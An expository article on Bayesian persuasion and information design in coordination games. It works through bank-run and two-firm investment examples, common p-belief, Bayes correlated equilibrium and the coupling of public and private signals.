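# Bayesian persuasion and information design in coordination games: how information structures change the set of equilibria

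## Coordination games, signals and beliefs about beliefs

Information design is a branch of game theory that studies how behaviour changes when someone changes what people know but not their options or payoffs. In its simplest case, Bayesian persuasion, a sender chooses what a single receiver will learn. When there are several receivers, each also has to guess what the others have learned and what they will do. Guessing is hardest in coordination games, where an action has a higher payoff when others take it too. These games often have several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. New information can add, remove or shift these equilibria.

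A bank run is a standard example. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) uses a version in which two depositors each choose to stay with a bank or to run. Running pays 0. Staying pays θ, a measure of the bank's health, if the other depositor stays, and θ − 1 if the other runs. Suppose both know that θ is 1/2. Staying then pays 0.5 if the other stays and −0.5 if the other runs, so each wants to do what the other does, and both staying and both running are equilibria. If they know that θ is 3/2, staying is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium is for both to stay. If they know that θ is −1/2, running is dominant, and the only equilibrium is for both to run.

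Economists call the underlying property strategic complementarity, meaning that a player's gain from a higher action grows as others choose higher actions. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, find it in models of technology adoption, arms races and macroeconomic slumps as well as bank runs. They prove that such a game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and that all behaviour lies between the two once players have repeatedly ruled out dominated strategies. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, explain that if each player also benefits when others choose higher actions, the highest equilibrium is the best one for everybody and the lowest is the worst. One can find the lowest equilibrium by starting with nobody acting and letting each player respond as well as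 possible, repeatedly, until nothing changes.

### Basic game and information structure

The depositors above knew θ. People usually do not know the fact that matters, so a model has to specify what each of them has seen. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) follow the common practice of splitting such a model into two parts.

The basic game contains the players, their actions, the possible states (the uncertain facts that affect payoffs), the payoff from every combination of actions and state, and a prior, which gives the probability ψ(θ) of each state θ before anyone learns anything. The information structure contains the signals each player might receive and a rule π, which gives the joint probability of all the players' signals in each state. With two players, π(t₁, t₂ | θ) is the probability that player 1 receives t₁ and player 2 receives t₂ when the state is θ. The joint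 probability matters because a player's signal is evidence about the other player's signal as well as about the state.

Players extract that evidence with Bayes' rule. After seeing t₁, player 1 gives the combination of state θ and signal t₂ the probability

ψ(θ) π(t₁, t₂ | θ) / [the sum of the same product over all states and all signals of player 2].

Everyone uses the same ψ in this calculation. This is the common prior assumption, which Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe as standard in game theory. It is a strong assumption because it means people can disagree only if they have received different signals.

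A strategy assigns an action to each signal a player might receive. Strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, after every signal that can occur, each player's assigned action gives the highest expected payoff, given the updated beliefs and the other players' strategies. Milgrom and Roberts cite a result by Xavier Vives that a family of games with complementarities still has them when players have private information about the payoffs. A highest and a lowest equilibrium therefore exist under any information structure, though the two may coincide.

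### The investment example

A version of the two-firm game in Bergemann and Morris's survey shows most of the effects of information on coordination. The state is Bad or Good, each with probability 1/2. A firm that does not invest gets 0. A firm that invests alone gets −1 in Bad and 0.55 in Good. If both invest, each gets 0.1 more. The tables list firm 1's payoff first.

| State Bad | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not |
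|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests | −0.9, −0.9 | −1, 0 |
| Firm 1 does not | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

| State Good | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.55, 0 |
| Firm 1 does not | 0, 0.55 | 0, 0 |

Let b be a firm's belief that the state is Bad, and q the probability it gives to the other firm's investing. Its expected payoff from investing is

−b + 0.55(1 − b) + 0.1q = 0.55 − 1.55b + 0.1q.

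The extra 0.1 is the same in both states, so the firm needs to know only how likely the other firm is to invest overall, not in each state.

Without any signals, b is 0.5 and investing pays −0.225 + 0.1q. This is negative even if the other firm is sure to invest, so neither firm invests. If both firms learn the state, investing pays at least 0.55 in Good and at most −0.9 in Bad, so both invest in Good and neither does in Bad. The game has exactly one equilibrium with or without this information. Unlike the depositors at θ = 1/2, the firms have no coordination problem once they know the state.

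The problem appears at intermediate beliefs. Suppose both firms hold the same b, and each knows that the other holds it. A firm that expects the other to stay out (q = 0) gains from investing if b is below 0.55/1.55, or about 0.355. A firm that expects the other to invest (q = 1) gains if b is below 0.65/1.55, or about 0.419. Below 0.355, investing is dominant, so both firms invest. Above 0.419, neither does. Between the two values, each firm wants to match the other, so both investing and neither investing are equilibria. At b = 0.4, investing pays 0.03 if the other firm invests and −0.07 if it does not. A third equilibrium at that belief has each firm investing with probability 0.7, but it is fragile because a firm that thinks the other is even slightly more likely to invest than that will invest for certain.

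The width of the middle band is 0.1/1.55, so the band grows in proportion to the bonus for investing together and disappears without it. Signals can move the firms' shared belief into or out of the band. For example, both firms might read a forecast that is always "high" in Good, while in Bad it is "high" with probability f and "low" otherwise. After "low", the firms know the state is Bad and stay out. After "high", they assign probability f/(1 + f) to Bad. The last column of the table gives the bad-state investment rate, the probability that each firm invests when the state is Bad. It excludes the fragile equilibrium.

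| f, the chance of "high" in Bad | b after "high" | Equilibria after "high" | Bad-state investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full information) | 0 | both invest | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.333 | both invest | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 | both invest, or neither does | 2/3 or 0 |
| 4/5 | 0.444 | neither invests | 0 |
| 1 (no information) | 0.5 | neither invests | 0 |

The first two rows each have only one equilibrium, with more investment in the second row than in the first. At f = 2/3 there is a second equilibrium, so the information alone no longer determines what the firms do. At f = 4/5 the equilibrium with investment disappears. Information changes which choice is best in a problem with a single decision-maker, but here it also changes the number of equilibria, because of the middle band.

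### Public signals, private signals and higher-order beliefs

The forecast is a public signal because both firms see it and both know that both see it. A private signal reaches only its recipient, although it may be correlated with the signals of others. Suppose that each firm commissions its own forecast with f = 2/3, and that the two forecasts are independent in Bad. A firm that reads "high" assigns probability 0.4 to Bad, as before. This is its first-order belief, a belief about the state.

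Its beliefs about the other firm do change. With the public forecast, a firm that read "high" was certain that the other also held b = 0.4. Now the other firm is certain to have read "high" if the state is Good, but has only a 2/3 chance of having done so if the state is Bad. The firm therefore believes that the other read "high" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.87, and that it read "low" and knows the state is Bad with probability of about 0.13. These beliefs about another's beliefs are called second-order beliefs. Third-order beliefs concern what the other firm thinks about one's own beliefs, and so on. Game theorists call all beliefs above the first order higher-order beliefs.

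Higher-order beliefs affect behaviour through q, the probability a firm assigns to the other investing. At b = 0.4 a firm invests only if q is at least 70 per cent. The other firm's choice depends on what it has read and what it expects the first firm to do, and this chain of expectations has no natural end. *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (2026), which studies behaviour under common certainty of rationality, describes the space of information structures and the higher-order beliefs they encode as vast and generally intractable to search.

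For many coordination problems, common p-belief is an adequate summary of the whole sequence of beliefs about beliefs. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replace certainty with a probability p. An event is common p-belief when each player gives it a probability of p or more, also gives a probability of p or more to all players' doing so, and so on at every further level.

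*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows with a small example that a finite number of levels is not enough. There are six equally likely states, numbered 1 to 6. Agent 1 recognises states 3 and 4 when they occur but cannot tell 1 from 2, or 5 from 6. Agent 2 learns only whether the state is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. The event is {1, 2, 3}, p is 0.6, and the true state is 3.

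- Agent 1 is certain of the event and agent 2 gives it probability 2/3, so both believe it strongly enough. The same holds in state 1 and in no other state.
- Agent 1 is certain that the state is 1 or 3, and agent 2 gives that probability 2/3. Both therefore believe strongly enough that both believe the event. This second level holds only in state 3, because in state 1 agent 1 cannot rule out state 2.
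- Agent 2 gives state 3 itself a probability of only 1/3, and the third level fails.

The event is thus not common 0.6-belief, although the first two levels gave no sign of trouble.

Common p-belief can be established without checking infinitely many levels of belief one at a time. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, call an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. If a p-evident event happens, and everyone believes some fact with probability at least p whenever it does, that fact is common p-belief.

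Morris and Shin apply the idea to two generals who win only if they attack together and the enemy is unprepared. The first general knows whether the enemy is prepared and, if it is not, sends a single message, which is lost with probability ε. If the message arrives, the second general is certain that it has arrived and the first gives this probability 1 − ε, so the arrival is (1 − ε)-evident. Both are also certain that the enemy is unprepared, which makes that fact common (1 − ε)-belief. If the payoffs are 1 for victory, −M for a failed attack and 0 for holding back, a general who knows that the enemy is unprepared will attack when the other attacks with probability at least M/(M + 1). A joint attack is therefore an equilibrium whenever ε is at most 1/(M + 1), which is 1/10 when M = 9.

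The firms with separate forecasts are in a similar position. When both have read "high", each assigns a probability of about 0.87 to the other having read "high", and the event that both have done so is common 0.87-belief. That exceeds the 0.7 they need, so investing after "high" remains an equilibrium, though the expected payoff falls from 0.03 to about 0.017. Morris and Shin report the general result for games with finitely many actions: a strict equilibrium (one in which every player would lose by deviating) under common knowledge of the payoffs survives when the payoffs are only common p-belief, provided p is close enough to 1. The result can fail with a continuum of actions, and they give an example in which the players ignore their information altogether, however close p is to 1.

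### The designer

So far the information structure has been taken as given. Information design adds a designer, called the sender in the persuasion literature, who chooses it. In the investment example, the designer could be a government that wants as much investment as possible, whatever the state. The government can choose only what the firms learn. It cannot change their payoffs or order them to invest.

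The designer first commits to a rule that turns states into signals. The state then occurs, the firms receive their signals, and they act. Commitment means that the designer cannot revise the rule or misreport its result after the state has occurred. Without commitment, a government that wanted investment would be tempted to announce "high" in every state, and firms that expected this would ignore the announcement. Bergemann and Morris use commitment to separate information design from models of cheap talk and signalling, in which an informed party picks a message after learning the state. The designer never needs to know the state, just as a doctor can choose what a diagnostic test will reveal without knowing the patient's condition.

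Bergemann and Morris concede that commitment may be a problematic assumption in many settings. The assumption is easiest to defend when a fixed procedure produces the signals, and harder to defend when an official can decide what to publish after seeing the results.

Besides the literal reading of information design, in which the designer is real, they give a metaphorical one, in which the designer is an analyst's device. An economist may know the payoffs in a market but have little idea what the firms in it have observed. The economist can still find the most investment there could be in Bad under any signals by solving the problem of an imaginary designer who wants to maximize it. Bergemann and Morris used this method with Tibor Heumann to bound how much total output in an economy could vary, though nobody in that economy was trying to make it vary. The calculation is the same on both readings,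 and its central condition is obedience, which requires that an agent do at least as well by following a recommendation as by doing anything else. The worry about commitment applies only to the literal reading, because an imaginary designer has no promise to keep. On the metaphorical reading, the solution describes what could happen under information that the firms may already have.

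## Which outcomes some information structure can produce

The firms' forecasts could have any number of readings, reach one firm or both, and depend on each other in any way, so there are too many information structures to search one by one. It is easier to start from outcomes, meaning joint distributions of states and actions, and find which of them some information structure would produce. A designer, real or hypothetical, can then pick the best of those.

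### One agent

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, introduce the one-agent case with a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and chooses an investigation but must by law report its full result. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation leads to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The best investigation for the prosecutor always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of the time, despite knowing that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor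 designed the investigation to secure convictions.

The judge's belief in guilt ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.3, the prior, and the same holds for any signal. If signal s occurs with overall probability τ(s) and leads to the posterior belief μₛ, Bayes' rule can be written as

μₛ(θ) τ(s) = π(s | θ) ψ(θ).

If we sum this equation over all signals, the right-hand side becomes ψ(θ), because the probabilities of the signals in a given state sum to 1. The posteriors therefore average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible.

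The designer can produce every such spread. Take any finite list of beliefs μₛ with weights τ(s) that average to the prior, and let signal s occur in state θ with probability

π(s | θ) = μₛ(θ) τ(s) / ψ(θ).

These probabilities sum to 1 in each state because the beliefs average to the prior. An agent who sees signal s and applies Bayes' rule ends up with belief μₛ. Rational updating therefore requires only that signals that raise the agent's belief in a state be offset, on average, by signals that lower it.

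Let v(μ) be the designer's expected payoff when the agent holds belief μ and acts on it. A spread of beliefs gives the designer the average of v over those beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. If the prior is split into two beliefs, this average is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph of v. The highest payoff the designer can achieve at each prior is given by the concave envelope of v, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below v. The designer gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope is higher than v at the prior.

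The designer does best to reveal nothing if v is concave and everything if v is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician wants the policy to equal the state ω, so she sets it to the expected value of ω, m. The lobbyist wants the policy to be αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme policy, and loses the square of the policy's distance from that target. Apart from terms whose average no signal can change, the lobbyist's payoff is (2α − 1)m². This is convex if α is above 1/2, so the lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study, and concave if α is below 1/2, so the lobbyist commissions no study. How extreme ω* is does not affect this choice, because it changes the lobbyist's expected loss by the same amount under every study.

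In the investment example, suppose there is only one firm, so there is no bonus for investing together. The firm invests if b, its belief that the state is Bad, is at most about 0.355. A government that wants investment gets 1 up to that belief and 0 beyond it, so its payoff is a step instead of a curve. The envelope is flat at 1 up to 0.355 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at b = 1. At the prior of 0.5, its height is 0.5/(1 − 0.355), or 0.775. The sloping line joins the beliefs 0.355 and 1, so the best signal leads to a belief of 0.355 with probability 0.775 and a belief of 1 with probability 0.225. By the formula for π, the government should always recommend investing when the state is Good, and recommend it with probability 0.55 when the state is Bad.

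The firm invests more often than the 0.5 probability under full information, but it gains nothing from the advice. When told to invest, it expects a payoff of exactly 0, the same as from staying out. Full information would have been worth 0.275 to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent agent does what the designer prefers. With one agent, this assumption matters little, because the firm would strictly prefer to follow a recommendation to invest if the government made it in Bad with probability 0.549.

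One can also find the solution without mentioning beliefs. Let p_B and p_G be the probabilities that the government recommends investing in Bad and in Good. A firm that follows the recommendation to invest gets −1 with probability ½p_B and 0.55 with probability ½p_G, so it is willing to follow if

p_B ≤ 0.55 p_G.

The firm must also be willing to stay out when told to, but this rules out no further outcomes, because it would stay out without any advice. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris plot the pairs (p_B, p_G) that satisfy the condition. They form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), where the firm learns nothing, at (0, 1), where it learns the state, and at (0.55, 1), which the government likes best. The triangle does not depend on what the government wants, so a government hostile to investment would pick (0, 0) from the same triangle.

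### Obedience with several agents

The envelope method does not extend easily to agents who care about one another's actions and receive private signals. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that such agents may act differently at the same beliefs about the state, depending on which signals led to them. A bidder in an auction, for example, may bid differently against well-informed rivals than against ignorant ones. The same difficulty arises with the two firms, which held the same b after reading "high" whether the forecast was public or separate, but held different beliefs in the two cases about what the other had read. The method still works if the designer can use only public signals, because all agents then share one belief. In general, an envelope would have to cover hierarchies of beliefs about beliefs, and Bergemann and Morris caution that this approach does not always help solve a problem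 that lacks special structure.

Recommendations extend more easily. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) recalls the classical picture of a mediator who sees the state and then privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations may be correlated. Write aᵢ for the action of agent i, a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the others, and uᵢ for agent i's payoff. Let σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) be the probability that the mediator recommends this combination in state θ. Obedience requires that, for every agent i, every action aᵢ the mediator might recommend and every alternative aᵢ′,

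Σ ψ(θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ).

Both sums run over all states θ and all combinations a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. The left side is agent i's payoff from following the recommendation aᵢ, and the right side is the payoff from taking aᵢ′ instead while everyone else follows theirs. The probabilities are the same on both sides because the agent learns the same thing from the recommendation whether or not it complies. Strictly, the agent should use probabilities conditional on having received aᵢ, but that would divide both sides by the total probability of aᵢ, which is positive, and leave the inequality unchanged.

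A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of states and actions that satisfies all these inequalities and gives each state its prior probability ψ(θ). The definition does not involve signals or beliefs about beliefs. The action recommended to an agent is evidence about both the state and the other agents' actions, and the inequalities account for both.

If agents already have signals of their own, the mediator can let the recommendations depend on these too. Agent i's inequality must then hold separately for each signal tᵢ the agent might have:

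Σ ψ(θ) π(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ | θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now also runs over the others' signals t₋ᵢ. Agents who know more thus impose more conditions on the mediator.

### Turning signals into recommendations

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, prove that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium when agents receive additional information. Oyama (2023), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, sets out the proof for agents who start with no signals, showing that an outcome can arise in equilibrium if and only if it is obedient.

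Start with any information structure, however elaborate, and any equilibrium of the game it creates.

1. Sort each agent's signals by the action the agent takes after them. If an agent randomizes after some signal, let the designer draw the action instead and include the result in the signal.
2. Replace each signal with the name of the action it leads to. An agent who used to receive one of many signals that led to investing now simply hears "invest".
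3. Suppose everyone follows these recommendations. All agents then take the same actions as before in every contingency, so the joint distribution of states and actions has not changed.
4. Check that each agent wants to follow. After every one of the old signals that led to investing, investing was at least as good as staying out. An agent who hears "invest" knows only that one of these signals occurred, so its expected gain from investing is a weighted average of the old gains. An average of numbers that are zero or more is itself zero or more.

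Suppose, for example, that the two firms see a public forecast with three readings. In Good it is "excellent" or "fair" with probability 1/2 each. In Bad it is "excellent" with probability 0.1, "fair" with probability 0.25 and "poor" otherwise. The belief b is 0.167 after "excellent" and 0.333 after "fair". Both are below 0.355, so both firms invest after either reading, and they stay out after "poor". When both invest, each firm's expected payoff is 0.392 after "excellent" and 0.133 after "fair". Merging these two readings gives a single reading, "invest", which occurs with probability 0.675. The firms' belief after "invest" is 0.259, which is still below 0.355, so they invest in the same circumstances as before, though they know less. Their expected payoff after "invest" is 0.248, the average of 0.392 and 0.133 weighted by how often each reading occurs.

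The averaging does not work in reverse, because a firm may follow a vague recommendation but refuse to follow it if it learns more. For example, the lone firm that the government persuaded to invest at b = 0.355 would stay out if it learned that the state was Bad. Bergemann and Morris conclude that a designer never has reason to tell agents more than they will use to choose their actions.

For the other half of the proof, we start with an obedient distribution σ and use it as an information structure. Each signal is a recommended action, and the designer draws the recommendations with probabilities σ(a | θ). Obedience means that no agent can gain by deviating from its recommendation if all the others follow theirs. Following the recommendations is therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and it produces σ.

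Economists call this kind of argument a revelation principle. It is useful because it replaces infinitely many information structures with a finite set of inequalities. These inequalities and the designer's expected payoff are linear in the probabilities σ, so finding the best outcome is a linear programme, which standard algorithms can solve. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris list the argument's assumptions: every information structure is feasible, information is free, there is only one designer, and everything happens once. For the case where players acquire their own information at a cost, *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* derives a condition called separation, which outcomes must satisfy in addition to obedience.

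### The equilibrium that the designer prefers

The second half of the proof shows that following the recommendations is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. A designer who treats every Bayes correlated equilibrium as available therefore implicitly assumes that agents will play the intended equilibrium even if the same signals allow another. Oyama makes this best-case selection explicit by having the designer maximize twice, first over the equilibria of each information structure and then over the information structures.

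With a single agent, selection only breaks ties, but with two firms it can determine whether both invest or both stay out. The public forecast with f = 2/3 left the firms in the middle band after "high". Renaming "high" as "invest" gives them no new reason to expect each other to follow or ignore the recommendation. Both are willing to follow it if each expects the other to, and both stay out if each expects the other to ignore it.

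How much this matters depends on the purpose of the calculation. An analyst who wants to know the highest investment rate that could occur under any information is right to select the most favourable equilibrium. A government about to publish a forecast may get the other equilibrium. If it wants to guard against that, it can no longer consider only signals that are recommendations.

### Mediators who know less

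Bayes correlated equilibrium extends correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974 for games with no uncertainty about payoffs. With only one possible state, the sums over θ disappear from the obedience inequalities, leaving Aumann's definition. The mediator then has nothing to reveal about payoffs and can only coordinate the players' actions.

Coordinating players' actions can be valuable even when they learn nothing new about the state. When the two depositors know that θ is 1/2, each gains as much from staying if the other stays as it loses if the other runs. A depositor will therefore obey a recommendation, whether to stay or to run, if the probability that both receive it is at least the probability that only this depositor does. A mediator can satisfy this condition by tossing a coin and telling both to stay on heads and both to run on tails. The depositors then always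 match while each stays half the time, which they could not achieve by randomizing independently.

The same mediator could not change what the two firms do, because at the prior each stays out whatever the other does. The government can get the firms to invest only because its recommendations depend on the state.

In an intermediate case, the players have private information but the mediator has none of its own. *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information* (Forges, 1993) examines several ways of extending Aumann's idea to such games and shows that they are not equivalent. In Bergemann and Morris's terms, the recommendations in all of them may depend on the players' signals but not on anything further about the state. Suppose each firm has its own forecast with f = 2/3 and the mediator sees both. If both are "high", the mediator can infer only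 that the state is Bad with probability 4/13. The designer in the theorem could still make different recommendations in the Good and Bad states.

The Bayesian solution is the broadest of the five definitions, because the mediator observes all the players' signals directly. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator has to ask for the signals, so players must also be willing to report them truthfully. In a strategic form correlated equilibrium, the mediator cannot ask, and instead gives each player a plan with an action for every signal the player might hold. Each change restricts the mediator further, so every strategic form correlated equilibrium is a communication equilibrium, and every communication equilibrium is a Bayesian solution. The remaining two definitions allow recommendations to correlate players' actions but not to change a player's beliefs about the others' signals. All five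 satisfy obedience, so their outcomes are also Bayes correlated equilibria.

Economists have not agreed on which of these is the right generalization of Aumann's concept, which Aumann later justified as the consequence of common knowledge of rationality under a common prior. Forges argued in 1993 for one of the last two, the agent normal form correlated equilibrium, and returned to the definitions in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) because of a mistake in the earlier paper. Bergemann and Morris favour a version in which the mediator may use the state but may not change anyone's beliefs or higher-order beliefs about it. The disagreement is about what rationality implies when the players' information is fixed, so it does not affect the theorem, which covers every kind of additional information.

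### The two-firm problem as a linear programme

A rule for recommending actions to two firms in two states has eight probabilities, but symmetry reduces the number. If a rule is obedient, so is the rule with the firms' names exchanged, and so is the average of the two, because the obedience inequalities are linear. A government that values both firms' investment equally does as well with the average, so it only needs to consider rules that treat the firms alike. Four numbers describe such a rule: p_B and p_G, now the probabilities that a given firm invests in Bad and in Good, and r_B and r_G, the probabilities that both do. The table gives the probability of each combination of actions in Bad, and the probabilities in Good have the same form.

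| State Bad | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests | r_B | p_B − r_B |
| Firm 1 does not | p_B − r_B | 1 − 2p_B + r_B |

None of these entries can be negative, so r_B must be at least max{0, 2p_B − 1} and at most p_B.

Consider a firm told to invest. In Bad it loses 1 whenever it invests and recovers 0.1 if the other firm invests too, which contributes −p_B + 0.1r_B. In Good the contribution is 0.55p_G + 0.1r_G. Each state has probability 1/2, but this factor does not affect the sign. The firm obeys if

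0.55p_G + 0.1(r_B + r_G) − p_B ≥ 0.

A firm told to stay out must not prefer to invest. The probabilities that it hears "stay out" are 1 − p_B in Bad and 1 − p_G in Good, and the probabilities that it does so while the other firm invests are p_B − r_B and p_G − r_G. It obeys if

−(1 − p_B) + 0.55(1 − p_G) + 0.1(p_B − r_B + p_G − r_G) ≤ 0.

Oyama shows that this second condition follows from the first. The two left-hand sides sum to −0.45 + 0.1(p_B + p_G), which measures the payoff of a firm that invests regardless of the government's recommendation. This sum is at most −0.25, because p_B and p_G cannot exceed 1. If the first expression is zero or more, the second must therefore be −0.25 or less. Investing regardless of the recommendation has a negative payoff even if the other firm always invests, so if investing is worthwhile when the government recommends it, it must be a mistake when the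 government does not.

The expected number of firms that invest is p_B + p_G. The government's problem is therefore to

- maximize p_B + p_G
- subject to 0.55p_G + 0.1(r_B + r_G) − p_B ≥ 0,
- with max(0, 2p_B − 1) ≤ r_B ≤ p_B ≤ 1 and max(0, 2p_G − 1) ≤ r_G ≤ p_G ≤ 1.

Without the bonus of 0.1, the obedience condition would be p_B ≤ 0.55p_G, as it was for the single firm. The bonus adds the probabilities that both firms invest to the condition, so the government has to consider how the firms' actions are correlated as well as how often each invests.

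The next table shows whether some of the forecasts described earlier satisfy the obedience condition, assuming that firms invest whenever they read "high". The last column gives the left-hand side of the condition.

| Information | p_B | r_B | p_G | r_G | Obedience to "invest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Public forecast, f = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
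| Separate forecasts, f = 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 |
| Public forecast, f = 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 1 | −0.07 |

The last row fails the test, which agrees with the earlier finding that neither firm invests after "high" when f = 4/5. The theorem also shows that a bad-state investment rate of 80 per cent is impossible under any information structure, public or private, and in any equilibrium. Since r_B cannot exceed p_B, and neither p_G nor r_G can exceed 1, the left-hand side is at most −0.07 for every rule with p_B = 4/5.

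## Public and private signals with the same marginals

In the obedience condition for the two firms, p_B and p_G are marginal probabilities for one firm at a time, while r_B and r_G depend on the joint distribution of the firms' actions. A joint distribution with given marginals is called a coupling of them. A public forecast and a pair of private forecasts can recommend investment to each firm equally often and differ only in their coupling. The coupling's importance to a designer depends first on whether the firms care about each other's actions.

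### Agents who do not affect one another

Suppose there is no bonus for investing together. Each firm then obeys "invest" if p_B ≤ 0.55p_G, whatever the other firm hears. The same thing happens in any game where agent i's payoff depends only on the state and agent i's own action. The others' actions drop out of the obedience inequality, which leaves

Σ ψ(θ) σᵢ(aᵢ | θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, θ)] ≥ 0,

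where σᵢ(aᵢ | θ) is the marginal probability that agent i receives the recommendation aᵢ in state θ. The designer can therefore fix marginals that satisfy these inequalities, one agent at a time, and then couple them within each state in any way. Equilibrium selection is no longer an issue either. As Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, point out, each agent does best to follow its recommendation whether or not the others follow theirs.

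Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, solve problems of this kind for a sender who wants a group of agents to adopt a product. Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, restate the solution for two states. In Good, the sender recommends adoption to everyone. In Bad, the sender can recommend it to agent i with probability at most

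ℓᵢ = min{1, [ψ(Good)/ψ(Bad)] × [i's gain from adopting in Good / i's loss from adopting in Bad]}.

This number is the agent's persuasion level, which is 0.55 for each firm. The sender now only has to choose, for the Bad state, a joint distribution over sets of adopters that respects these levels. Babichenko and Barman note that the sender's best payoff in Bad is again the value of a concave envelope. Here it is the envelope of the sender's payoff as a function of who adopts, evaluated at the list of persuasion levels instead of at the prior.

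With two firms, the choice comes down to one number. Let the government's payoff be 0 if no firm invests, V₁ if one does and V₂ if both do. Its expected payoff in Bad is

2p_B V₁ + r_B (V₂ − 2V₁).

With p_B fixed at 0.55, only r_B is left to choose. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, the probability that two events with probabilities p and q both happen can be anything from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q), so r_B can be anything from 0.1 to 0.55.

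| Coupling in Bad, with p_B = 0.55 | Both firms invest | At least one invests |
|---|---|---|
| Always together (public signal) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Independent | 0.3025 | 0.7975 |
| As little overlap as possible | 0.10 | 1 |

The expected number of investing firms is 1.1 in every row, so a government that cares only about this number is indifferent among the three. If V₂ is more than 2V₁, the objective is supermodular, meaning that the second investment is worth more than the first, and the public signal is best. If V₂ is less than 2V₁, the objective is submodular, and the government wants the recommendations to overlap as little as possible.

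Arieli and Babichenko prove that with a supermodular objective and any number of agents, the best policy correlates the recommendations to adopt as strongly as possible. The sender can draw one number between 0 and 1 and recommend adoption to every agent whose persuasion level is above it. If all the levels are equal, everyone gets the same recommendation and the signal is public. Otherwise the sets of adopters are nested. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example with three buyers whose levels are 1, 0.5 and 0.001. When the product is bad, the seller recommends it to the first buyer alone with probability 0.5, to the first two with probability 0.499 and to all three with probability 0.001. These recommendations have to stay private because all three buyers get one when the product is good, so anyone who learned that the third buyer had not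 received one would know that the product was bad.

With more than two agents, separating recommendations is harder than aligning them. If three firms each invest with probability 0.5, an average of 1.5 firms invest, so at least two must sometimes invest together. If the objective is submodular and depends only on the number of investors, the best coupling has exactly one firm investing half the time and exactly two investing the other half. Arieli and Babichenko solve the persuasion problem for objectives of this kind.

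For other submodular objectives where more adoption is never worse, Dughmi and Xu show that with two states a sender who draws each agent's recommendation independently gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible payoff. The sender does not need to know the objective to do this. To see where that fraction comes from, suppose there are n agents with a persuasion level of 1/n each, and the sender wants at least one adopter. In Bad, separated recommendations always produce one. Independent recommendations produce one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows, and a public signal produces one with probability only 1/n.

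With more than two states, the best marginals depend on the designer's objective, because an agent can be persuaded to adopt only so often in bad states, and the objective determines in which of those states the designer should persuade it. Dughmi and Xu prove that with m states, no policy chosen independently of the objective can guarantee more than a fraction 1/√(m − 1) of the best payoff.

### When the coupling enters the constraint

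With the bonus of 0.1, it is still best for both firms always to invest in Good, since this is what the government wants and it also makes "invest" more attractive to follow. Setting p_G = r_G = 1 turns the obedience condition into

p_B ≤ 0.65 + 0.1r_B.

Even if the government cares only about how often each firm invests, it now benefits from correlating the firms' signals. When the state is Bad, a firm that invests loses 0.9 instead of 1 if another firm also invests, so it will tolerate a higher chance of being misled.

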